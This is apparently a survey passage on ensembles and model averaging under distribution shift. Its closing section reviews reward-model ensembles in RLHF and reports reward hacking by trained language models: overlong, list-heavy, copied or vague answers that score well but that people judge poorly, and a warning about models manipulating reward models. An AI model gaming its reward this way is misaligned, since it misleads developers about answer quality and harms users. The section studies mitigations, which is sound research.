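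1. Group the inputs of all 512 cases into eight regions by k-means, without using the labels.
2. Divide the 205 diagnostic cases into five folds, with each region spread over the folds.
3. On four folds, fit one set of non-negative weights that sum to 1 for all regions together, and another set for each region. A region with fewer than five diagnostic cases keeps the common weights.
4. On the remaining fold, subtract the squared error of the regional blend from that of the common, or static, blend.
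5. Repeat this for every fold and for three random divisions into folds, and average the fifteen differences.

A positive result means regional weights should beat the static blend even after accounting for the error in estimating them. Without held-out folds, the difference could never be negative, because eight sets of weights always fit the cases used to estimate them at least as well as one set.

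Zhou and Lin compared this estimate with the gain on separate target test data, over twelve pairs of source and target. They also tried simpler diagnostics on the same labelled cases:

| Diagnostic | Rank correlation with the realised gain |
|---|---|
| Cross-fitted difference | 0.98 |
| Rise in the error of the equal average from source to target | 0.66 |
| The same difference without held-out folds | 0.36 |
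| Disagreement among the models | 0.02 |

The estimate had the right sign for all ten shifts on which the gain was not negligible. The researchers recorded their expectations before testing seven of the twelve shifts, and they expected no gain on emissions from a gas turbine. But the estimate for that shift was positive, and the gain was the largest of all.

Disagreement among the models is a weak sign that regional weights will help, because it improves the static blend too. In a simulation, Zhou and Lin made the models more diverse in general, which lowered the error of the best static blend by 0.058 and that of the best regional blend by only 0.022. Regional weights helped when the models failed in different ways in different regions and each region still had one good model. The gain was 0.091 when both conditions held and almost zero when only one did.

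The simulation also varied the number of labels, keeping the proportions for diagnosis, fitting and checking the same. The user realised 0.005 of a possible gain of about 0.12 with 64 labels, and 0.098 with 1,024. The gain was modest at 128 labels and became substantial at 256. These thresholds apply to five models and eight regions, and a larger pool would probably need more labels.

### A gate before deployment

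A predicted gain can still turn into a loss, so Zhou and Lin built a selector that falls back on the static blend. On the 215 fitting cases, it fits that blend and six alternatives, including regional weights, weights that vary smoothly with the inputs, and stacking with unrestricted weights and an added constant. On the 92 gate cases, it calculates how much each alternative lowers the squared error of each case. It takes the alternative with the largest average improvement d̄ and deploys it only if

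d̄ − 2.42·s/√92 > 0

where s is the standard deviation of the improvements. The factor 2.42 allows for having picked the best of six. The average improvement must therefore exceed about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an alternative whose true improvement is exactly that large would pass only about half the time.

Zhou and Lin fixed the selector and its success criteria before they downloaded four new datasets, and ran it three times on each. In ten of the twelve runs it kept the static blend, and so matched its error. In the other two, both on bicycle rentals in Seoul, it deployed smoothly varying weights and lowered the error by 11% and 16%. The caution was useful, since 40 of the 72 alternatives fitted in these runs would have raised the error. One of them, on the popularity of news articles, had more than 30 times the error of the static blend, and the gate rejected it.

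On the twelve earlier shifts, which the researchers already knew, the selector deployed an alternative in 22 of 36 runs and never did worse than the blend. It chose unrestricted stacking 11 times, smoothly varying weights 10 times and regional weights once. The diagnosis predicts the gain from regional weights well, but the selector chose them only once in 48 runs. Correcting an error that all the models share, which an added constant can do, often helped more.

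The selector does not use the diagnosis either. A user who only wants a safe combination could move the 205 diagnostic cases to the gate, which would lower the required improvement from 0.25 to 0.14 standard deviations. The gate has no exact guarantee, because its formula assumes that the average improvement is roughly normally distributed, and a few very large errors like those on the news data can make that assumption false.

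Checking a predictor takes more labels than choosing one, because it requires estimating the size of the error as well as the order of the candidates. If a classifier's target accuracy is 90%, measuring it to within five points takes about 140 randomly sampled labels, and measuring it to within two takes about 860. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar rule for prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the true one. Halving the permitted error in their coverage takes about four times as many labels. Without an assumption about the shift, source labels and unlabelled target inputs cannot replace those labels.

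### How far sixteen shifts generalise

When Zhou and Lin added the four new datasets to the twelve earlier shifts, the rank correlation between predicted and realised gain fell from 0.98 to 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.00. On the four new datasets alone it was 0.40, though four points are too few to conclude much. The predicted gain had the wrong sign for a protein dataset. For the news articles it was correctly negative but far too small in size. Regional weights would have raised the mean squared error there by about 7 times the outcome's variance on the source.

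The researchers also used five of the first twelve shifts to design the method, and they chose eight regions because that number worked well on those five. The datasets are all tables chosen by the same researchers, and the main experiments use one pool of five quite different models. Regional weights would probably help less with five fine-tuned copies of one network, because the copies would tend to fail in the same places.

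The labelled sample also represents the target better than a user's would. Zhou and Lin drew the 512 cases at random from the whole target, and in eight of the sixteen shifts the target is a later period. For flight delays, the source is January to June and the target is July to December, so the labelled flights come from all six later months. An airline setting its weights in mid-July would have no labels from December. In the Parkinson's data, the target is 1,943 voice recordings from 14 patients, and the labelled recordings come from the same patients as the test recordings. The test therefore measures how well the weights work for patients who already have some labelled recordings, as random folds did for the elk in Alberta.

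## Benchmarks of ensembles and averaged models under shift

Learning ensemble weights for the target distribution requires labelled target cases, which many users do not have. They can still weight every member equally, and most benchmarks of ensembles under shift test this version, usually with copies of one network trained from different random starts.

### Ensembles on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and evaluated them on test images corrupted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They compared an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of ten networks, with a single network and two less compute-intensive ways to calibrate confidence. Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by one number, tuned on held-out source data so that confidence matches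 accuracy. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and averages the predictions.

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are binned by confidence. The table shows the median and 75th percentile of this error over the 80 corrupted test sets.

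| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage was largest under severe corruption, where it was also the most accurate method. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but lost much of its benefit as corruption grew, because it had tuned the model's confidence to the source data. The first five networks provided most of the ensemble's gain, and adding more, up to 50, helped a little.

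The ensemble was not the best method on every test. In a test on advertising clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing categories in the data with random ones. The ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, against 0.097 for a single network, although the ensemble's predicted probabilities were better overall. Temperature scaling made calibration worse. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, the best method under strong shift was a Bayesian network that had the lowest accuracy on the source data, so choosing by source validation accuracy would have ruled it out.

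Later tests on CIFAR-10 support the main result. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a single network's accuracy fell from 94.1% on clean images to 55.8% at the strongest corruption level, and its calibration error rose from 0.034 to 0.323. A standard ensemble was the most accurate and best calibrated method in both conditions. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their parameters to reduce computation, behaved much like a single network. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) speeds up training by adding noise to a network's parameters to create the members. The resulting ensemble matched a standard ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images but was clearly worse calibrated on clean images.

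### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one network, so its gain might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in every layer of the single network, and found no improvement under medium or strong corruption. But this only roughly quadrupled the parameters, so the wider network was less than half the size of the ensemble.

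Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether an ensemble does better on the target than a single network with the same source score. For the single networks, they plotted source against target scores for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, as Miller and colleagues had done for accuracy on the line. They then trained five copies each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and built ensembles from four of the five copies.

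The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. Separate lines fitted to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Averaging four networks improved both the source and target scores, but the target score was no better than the line predicts for that source score. Results were similar for the log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer. The usual calibration error on the source did not predict calibration on the target well, even for single networks. A squared version of that error was more predictable, and by that measure ensembles were again no better calibrated on the target than single networks with equal source calibration.

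Abe and colleagues also found that a single WideResNet-18-4, a wider network than ResNet-18, matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The two models also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set, about as high as Abe and colleagues would expect between two equally good ensembles.

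The two studies are compatible. Ovadia and colleagues found that one particular wider network did not match an ensemble, whereas Abe and colleagues found that a network with the same source score as an ensemble also has the same target score. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network is not always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. Their result means that source validation is a fair way to choose between an ensemble and a larger network where models' source and target scores lie close to a line. Where the scores are more scattered, as Miller and colleagues found for some kinds of pixel noise, neither option's source score predicts its target score well.

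### Does disagreement carry extra information?

A common explanation for the good calibration of ensembles is that their members agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrain them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If so, disagreement would be a warning that no single network could give. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. For predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_C over C classes, they define the uncertainty as

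U(p) = 1 − Σ_c p_c²

which is 0 when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble,

U(average prediction) = diversity + average of the members' own U

where diversity is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5. Their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The average prediction is 0.7 and 0.3, with an uncertainty of 0.42, so diversity contributes the remaining 0.08.

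The test had three steps:

1. Compute both parts for every source image and every shifted image, using ensembles of five.
2. Compare diversity on the two sets of images. It was higher on the shifted ones, as the common explanation predicts.
3. Repeat the comparison among images on which the members' own average uncertainty is the same.

In the third step the difference almost disappeared. For every design and shift, it was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Shifted images therefore produce more disagreement because more of them leave the individual networks unsure, and measuring the disagreement adds little for a user who already knows how unsure the networks are. Diversity is still useful because, as in the ambiguity decomposition, it equals the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score is better than the members' average score. But it does not separate familiar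 from unfamiliar inputs in the way the explanation assumes.

Copies of one design may be too similar for an ensemble of them to show a benefit. Abe and colleagues therefore sorted their 137 and 78 networks into groups with similar source accuracy and built each ensemble from four networks drawn at random from one group, so that most members had different designs. These ensembles also stayed on the line. The tests cover neural networks on two photograph collections, and Abe and colleagues do not expect the results to hold automatically for random forests or boosted trees.

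### When networks can be averaged into one

Averaging the parameters of several networks leaves only one network to run, but it can fail badly. For example, a network might have two hidden units and add their outputs. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, replaces a negative result with 0, and multiplies what is left by a second weight. If both weights are 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second, the network returns its input unchanged. Swapping the two units gives a second network that does the same. Averaging the two networks makes every weight 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

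Networks trained from separate random starts can differ in just this way. For two networks a and b to be worth averaging, their accuracy should not dip on the straight line between them:

acc((1 − λ)θ_a + λθ_b) ≳ (1 − λ)·acc(θ_a) + λ·acc(θ_b) for every λ between 0 and 1

This property is called linear mode connectivity. *Model Ratatouille* (Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) summarises findings that it holds between two points in the same training run, and usually between separate runs that start from the same pre-trained network. When the networks are close together, the averaged network gives nearly the same output as an ensemble of them, and the difference between the two outputs grows with the square of the distance between the networks.

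Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, built on this with a method close to the model soups of Wortsman and colleagues:

1. Take a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and train only a new last layer for the task.
2. Train 20 copies of the result in full, each with its own learning rate, dropout, image distortions and order of the data. Keep these settings within a moderate range.
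3. From each run, keep the version with the best source validation accuracy.
4. Average the parameters of all 20, or choose the members with the greedy method from model soups.

The averaged model could perform worse than its members when the runs used extreme settings or started their last layers from different random values. The runs have to differ enough to make different errors, but not so much that networks on the straight line between their weights perform poorly.

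### Which part of the error averaging removes

For squared error, Ramé and colleagues split the expected target error of an average of M networks into

bias² + variance/M + covariance·(M − 1)/M + a term for the distance between the networks

Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much the predictions of individual runs vary around that average, and covariance measures how much they vary together. If bias² is 2, the variance is 4 and the covariance is 1, a single network has an error of 2 + 4 = 6. Ignoring the distance term, an average of 20 networks has an error of 2 + 4/20 + 1 × 19/20 = 3.15, and adding more networks can't bring it below 3.

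Under simplifying assumptions, Ramé and colleagues show that variance grows as the target inputs move away from the source inputs, because the training data then constrain the predictions less. Averaging should therefore help most under covariate shift. Conditional shift adds to the bias, because every run learns the same outdated relation between inputs and labels. If it raised bias² from 2 to 10 in the example, averaging would still remove 2.85 but leave an error of 11.15. Weight averaging did not help on Colored MNIST, where the correlation between colour and label reverses in the target data.

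### Averaging along one run

A user who trains only one network can average it over time. In the method of Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, training proceeds as usual, and after an early step t₀ a second copy stores the running mean of the parameters:

θ̂_t = [(t − t₀)·θ̂_{t−1} + θ_t]/(t − t₀ + 1)

Here θ_t is the network at training step t and θ̂_t is the average, which does not affect training. The user periodically scores the average on source validation data and keeps the version with the best score. To build an ensemble of averages, the user trains several networks independently in this way and averages the outputs of the resulting averaged models.

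Both papers tested their methods on five datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark that holds out one environment at a time. They used the same 50-layer network and validated on source data. The table shows average target accuracy. Its two blocks have different baselines because training in the second starts with a trained last layer.

| Predictor | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| *Arpit and colleagues* | |
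| Plain training | 64.0% |
| Output ensemble of six networks | 66.8% |
| Moving average of one run | 66.5% |
| Ensemble of six moving averages | 68.0% |
| *Ramé and colleagues (2022)* | |
| Plain training | 65.6% |
| Output ensemble of 20 networks | 67.2% |
| Average of 20 networks | 67.6% |
| Average of 60 networks | 68.0% |

The ensemble of averages beat plain training by four points on average, and by 2.0 to 5.9 points on each of the five datasets. None of the eight special training algorithms in the original DomainBed study beat plain training by more than a point. A single moving average provided much of the gain, doing almost as well as an ensemble of six ordinary networks with a sixth of the compute at inference. With a larger network pre-trained on 3.6 billion images, plain training reached 70.6%, the ordinary ensemble 74.7%, a single moving average 75.6% and the ensemble of averages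 76.6%.

Some of this gain may be specific to DomainBed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues had found that on Office-Home, a network did better when they retrained only its last layer than when they retrained everything. A moving average that starts early stays closer to the pre-trained network than the final weights do, so it may keep more of the useful ImageNet features. Averaging also improved accuracy even without any shift, from 77.1% to 83.6%, when Arpit and colleagues pooled all of Office-Home's environments and tested on held-out images from the same pool.

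### Does averaging make source validation more reliable?

During ordinary training, target accuracy can fluctuate sharply while source accuracy hardly changes. Arpit and colleagues measured the rank correlation between source and target accuracy within each training run on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife camera images, holding out each of four locations in turn.

| Held-out location | Ordinary network | Moving average |
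|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

With averaging, source validation became a much better guide to when to stop training. Part of the improvement may only reflect that source and target accuracy now both rise smoothly, so later versions of the model score higher on both. Averaging did not help with choosing between independently trained networks, because their source and target accuracy were still poorly correlated.

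Using source scores to choose which networks to average also gave mixed results. Ramé and colleagues (2022) found that greedy selection helped on Terra Incognita when the last layers started from random weights. It scored 50.5%, against 48.9% for averaging all the networks, because it left out some bad runs. In *Model Ratatouille*, greedy selection did worse than averaging them all on the same dataset, with 49.2% against 51.8%.

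In *Model Ratatouille*, Ramé and colleagues averaged more varied networks. They trained some copies of the pre-trained network on other datasets, such as paintings or animal photographs, then trained all the copies on the task and averaged them. With 20 networks, this raised average accuracy on DomainBed from 67.6% to 68.1%. Networks with different training histories made more varied errors, and averaging helped more when the errors were more varied. Averaging usually worked, but not when one of the extra datasets consisted of microscope images and the task was animal photographs or tumour slides.

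In one experiment they varied how many of eight averaged networks had the extra training. Source and target accuracy were unrelated across these averages, which they contrast with accuracy on the line. This finding does not overturn the result of Abe and colleagues, because Miller and colleagues had already found that training on other data can move a network to a different line. Similar mixtures also have similar scores, and even a tight linear trend ranks models poorly when their scores are close. Still, a user who picks the average with the best source score may give up some of the variety that helps on the target.

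### What M networks cost

The table counts cost in units of one network. *Dropout* is the Monte Carlo version with k runs.

| Predictor | Training runs | Networks to store | Runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout | 1 | 1 | k |
| Moving average of one run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of M networks | M | 1 | 1 |
| Output ensemble of M networks | M | M | M |
| Ensemble of M moving averages | M | M | M |

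A service that processes a million images a day with an ensemble of five networks needs five million network runs a day. The members can run in parallel, so each answer need not take longer, but the computing bill is still five times that of a single network. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that ensembles need no special loss function and no more tuning than a single network, so most of their cost is computing.

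The M training runs have often been done already. Someone who tries 20 settings and keeps the best network has trained 20 networks, and averaging them uses the 19 that source validation would discard. The fair comparison for Diverse Weight Averaging is therefore 67.6% against 65.6%, a gain of two points with no extra compute in training or use. Averaging 60 networks required three such searches and gained a further 0.4 points.

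*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) gives two reasons why ordinary ensembles of large pre-trained models are often impractical. Training and running several models can take too much compute, and members that start from the same pre-trained model are so similar that averaging their outputs gains little. The shared start that makes it safe to average parameters thus also limits the gain from averaging. Of these options, only output ensembles can combine models of different designs, such as a decision-tree model and a neural network.

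### Choosing weights to limit the damage

Equal weighting makes no use of source data about each ensemble member, but weights tuned to the source data can fail after a shift. A third approach uses source data to choose weights so that the ensemble's risk would rise slowly under many possible shifts. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) applies this idea to label shift.

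Let q_ref be the class frequencies in the source and q any other frequencies. The ensemble with weights w has a risk R(w, q), which is the average of its risks on the separate classes, weighted by q. The user sets a tolerated source risk τ. The fragility of w is the smallest κ such that

R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ·D(q, q_ref) for every q

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_j q_j·log(q_j/q_ref,j), which measures how far the frequencies have moved. The method looks for the weights with the lowest fragility.

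Suppose a common class makes up 90% of the source and a rare class 10%, and the user sets τ = 0.5.

| Weights | Risk on common class | Risk on rare class | Source risk | Fragility κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Second set | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Stacking would choose the first set, which has the lower source risk, while the robust method chooses the second. If the target contained only the rare class, the divergence would be log 10 ≈ 2.3, and the guaranteed upper bound on the risk would be 0.71 for the second set and 1.08 for the first.

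The algorithm repeats four steps until the weights stop changing:

1. Compute the ensemble's Brier score on each class for the current weights.
2. Calculate κ from these class risks.
3. Find the most damaging class frequencies, which are proportional to q_ref,j·exp(r_j/κ), where r_j is the risk on class j. This gives difficult classes more weight, and the smaller κ is, the more they get.
4. Choose new weights that minimise the risk under those frequencies, with a penalty for moving far from the old weights.

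Because the Brier score is quadratic in the weights, these steps need only a few averages computed once from the source data. On a dataset of news headlines, the whole calculation took 1.4 seconds.

### What the robust weights gained

Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models of up to 24 billion parameters on four text classification tasks. SST-5 involves sorting film reviews into five degrees of sentiment, and TREC involves sorting questions into six types. For these two, they raised the share of the class that the models found hardest in the test data, up to 100%. CivilComments involves detecting toxic online comments, with scores for different demographic groups, and HuffPost involves classifying headlines by topic, with test headlines from later years than the source data.

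The comparison included five other ways to tune weights. ERM minimises the average source loss, as stacking does. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst mixture of classes, and SRM does something similar but accounts for how classes resemble one another. IRM seeks weights that suit all classes at once. KL-RS also minimises fragility, but uses a slower algorithm and a different loss. The table shows accuracy in percent.

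| Method | SST-5, no shift | SST-5, hardest class only | TREC, hardest class only | CivilComments, worst group | HuffPost, worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.9 | 28.3 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 76.8 |
| IRM | 52.9 | 28.0 | 66.7 | 56.5 | 77.0 |
| SRM | 52.2 | 29.3 | 67.7 | 55.1 | 77.0 |
| KL-RS | 52.8 | 28.8 | 66.9 | 56.3 | 76.7 |
| Group DRO | 50.0 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 75.6 |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | 48.0 | 36.3 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 77.2 |

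Averaging with equal weights reached 25.1% on SST-5 and 61.7% on TREC when only the hardest class remained, less than any tuned version.

Without shift, the robust weights were 4.9 points worse than ERM on SST-5, but they were 8.0 points better on the hardest class alone. They were still behind ERM when that class supplied an extra 31% of the test data, and ahead at 45%. Cetinkaya and colleagues report that their method has the highest accuracy averaged over all shift levels, but on SST-5 that average mostly reflects large shifts, because the hardest class supplies at least an extra 56% of the test data at eight of the eleven levels. A user who expects mild shifts would do better on this task with ERM or a lower τ.

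The comparison also favours the new method in two ways. The method is designed for a shift towards classes on which the ensemble does badly, and the first two tests impose such a shift. Cetinkaya and colleagues also chose τ separately for each task, as high as the calculation allowed, but gave the other methods fixed settings from earlier work. KL-RS ran with a tolerance only 10% above the loss of ERM, so its results stayed close to ERM's. Part of the gap between the two fragility methods may come from that setting rather than the algorithm. On HuffPost, where the shift occurred over time, the new method led the next best by only 0.4 points in overall accuracy and 0.2 in the worst year.

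Calculating the weights takes little compute, but the user may have to run all eight language models on every input. Averaged over the shift levels, the ensemble reached 74.1% on TREC, compared with 71.3% for the best single model. On the other three tasks, it beat the best single model by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

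## Reward models, where training against the predictor causes the shift

In the examples so far, the choice of predictor didn't affect the target distribution. With a reward model, it does. A reward model predicts how much people would like a language model's answer, and developers train the language model to give answers with high predicted scores. This training changes the answers, which are the reward model's next inputs. Each candidate reward model therefore has its own target distribution, which nobody can sample before training a language model against that candidate.

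*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the typical results of training against a reward model as repetitive, overly long or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but people judge poorly. Researchers call this reward hacking. They use the term over-optimisation when true quality falls while the predicted score keeps rising.

### How a language model trains against a reward model

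A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. It gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry model converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1/(1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

If one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% probability that it is the preferred answer. Source validation measures the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher.

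Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more frequent, often with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64.

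### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

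The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and at d = 5 the answers are no better than at the start. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

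They distinguish two causes, the first of which is noise in the proxy. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, an answer whose proxy score is two points above average has, on average, a gold score only one point above average. The same effect makes a winning validation score too optimistic. Noise slows the rise of the gold score but cannot make it fall. The gold score can fall only when the answers leave the region of the training data, which is the second cause. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may give ever higher scores to ever longer answers, including lengths that no training pair contained.

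Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss held up equally well under best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data. This supports source validation, but all the proxies had the same architecture and were trained on labels from the same gold model. The setup also leaves out errors by human judges, who may prefer answers that only look right. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for language models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

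Fresh labels help, as they do for other shifts. Under the simplifying assumptions that α and β stay constant and distances add across rounds, collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model in k rounds raises the final gold score by βd·log k. The gold score can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same curve for methods that train a language model directly on the preference pairs.

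### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated this experiment with ensembles of five reward models, trained on identical data from different random seeds. They compared three rules for combining the members' scores r₁, …, r_k:

- mean: the average score
- worst case: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted: the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores

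The last two rules lower an answer's score when the members disagree about it. Suppose three reward models score three answers to a prompt, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | True value | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Off the topic | −1.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
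| Padded list | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Between the first two answers, the mean picks the wrong one because Model 1's error outweighs the other two models. The worst case and the uncertainty-weighted score both pick the correct answer. Once the padded list is available, all three rules choose it. Every member overrates it by about 2.5 points, so the lowest score is nearly as wrong as the highest and the variance is almost zero. The diversity term in the ambiguity decomposition is only 0.007, so averaging the members barely reduces the error.

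Taking the lowest score also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt changes none of its predictions. If Model 3's scores were all five points lower, the lowest score would always be Model 3's, and the ensemble would rank answers exactly as Model 3 does. Training can prevent this with a small penalty that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

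Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and in some runs reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score over that of the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising against the ensemble mean still led to over-optimisation, but using either of the two conservative rules did not.

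In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 ended it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality a lot. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5 times during training against the mean, but only by about 20% with the uncertainty-weighted score. So training against the mean moved the language model towards answers on which the reward models disagreed. An ensemble of four or five members was enough.

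These results probably overstate how much ensembles help. Reversing labels at random favours no particular kind of answer, but human judges may consistently favour, say, longer ones, and then every member of the ensemble learns the same bias.

### Human preferences and shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, mostly used real human preferences. They pre-trained five copies of a language model from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On the task of summarising Reddit posts, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so source validation gave little basis for choosing among them.

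The reward models differed much more when choosing answers. When two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pre-training run and 40% if they did not. The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat a summary from the starting model, according to a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences.

| Reward model used to choose | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
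|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pre-training | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pre-training | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

Ensembles helped at every size, and helped more when their members came from different pre-training runs, but a larger single model often did as well. One model with 3 billion parameters matched five separately pre-trained models with 770 million each, and one with 770 million clearly beat five with 220 million. The worst-case rule was slightly better than the mean for the smallest models (72.7% with different pre-training) and worse for the largest (88.3%), and Eisenstein and colleagues judged it worse overall.

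In reinforcement learning, a weaker KL penalty lets the language model optimize the reward further. With the smallest reward models, reducing the penalty's weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single model and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of five with different pre-training. The ensemble reduced the drop but did not prevent it. With the largest reward models, the same change raised both scores.

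Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five reward hacks that the ensembles did not stop. A model trained to be helpful gave about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the posts. A model rewarded for factual summaries wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The members of each ensemble gave high scores to the same features.

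Preferred summaries in the Reddit data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. All the reward models learned this small difference, and training against them then pushed summaries to lengths far beyond any in the data, where every member extrapolated in the same direction. The trees of a random forest similarly failed together on the buildings with 40% glazing. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves in general that, as an ensemble grows, the language model trained against it approaches the one that the members' average score would produce. This is the desired model if the members are unbiased, and a biased one if they share a bias.

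Disagreement may therefore be a poor guide to where a reward model is wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which choosing pairs to label by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected this was because all the ensemble members shared a pre-trained model.

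Shared errors also affect the evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a language model that had never seen the preference data, and found more reward hacking than they had with the evaluator trained on those data.

### Averaged reward models and the cost of ensembles

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the parameters of up to ten reward models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model. They tested this on Reddit summaries, using the same large language model to supply the preference labels and to judge the summaries. Training against the average of six reward models produced summaries that beat those from training against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten instead of six delayed the decline in quality but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four added models were less accurate.

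Ramé and colleagues ranked the reward models by accuracy on shifted, labelled summaries, information that source validation does not provide. The averages also beat an ensemble that combined two reward models' scores, but the researchers did not test larger ones because of the computation required.

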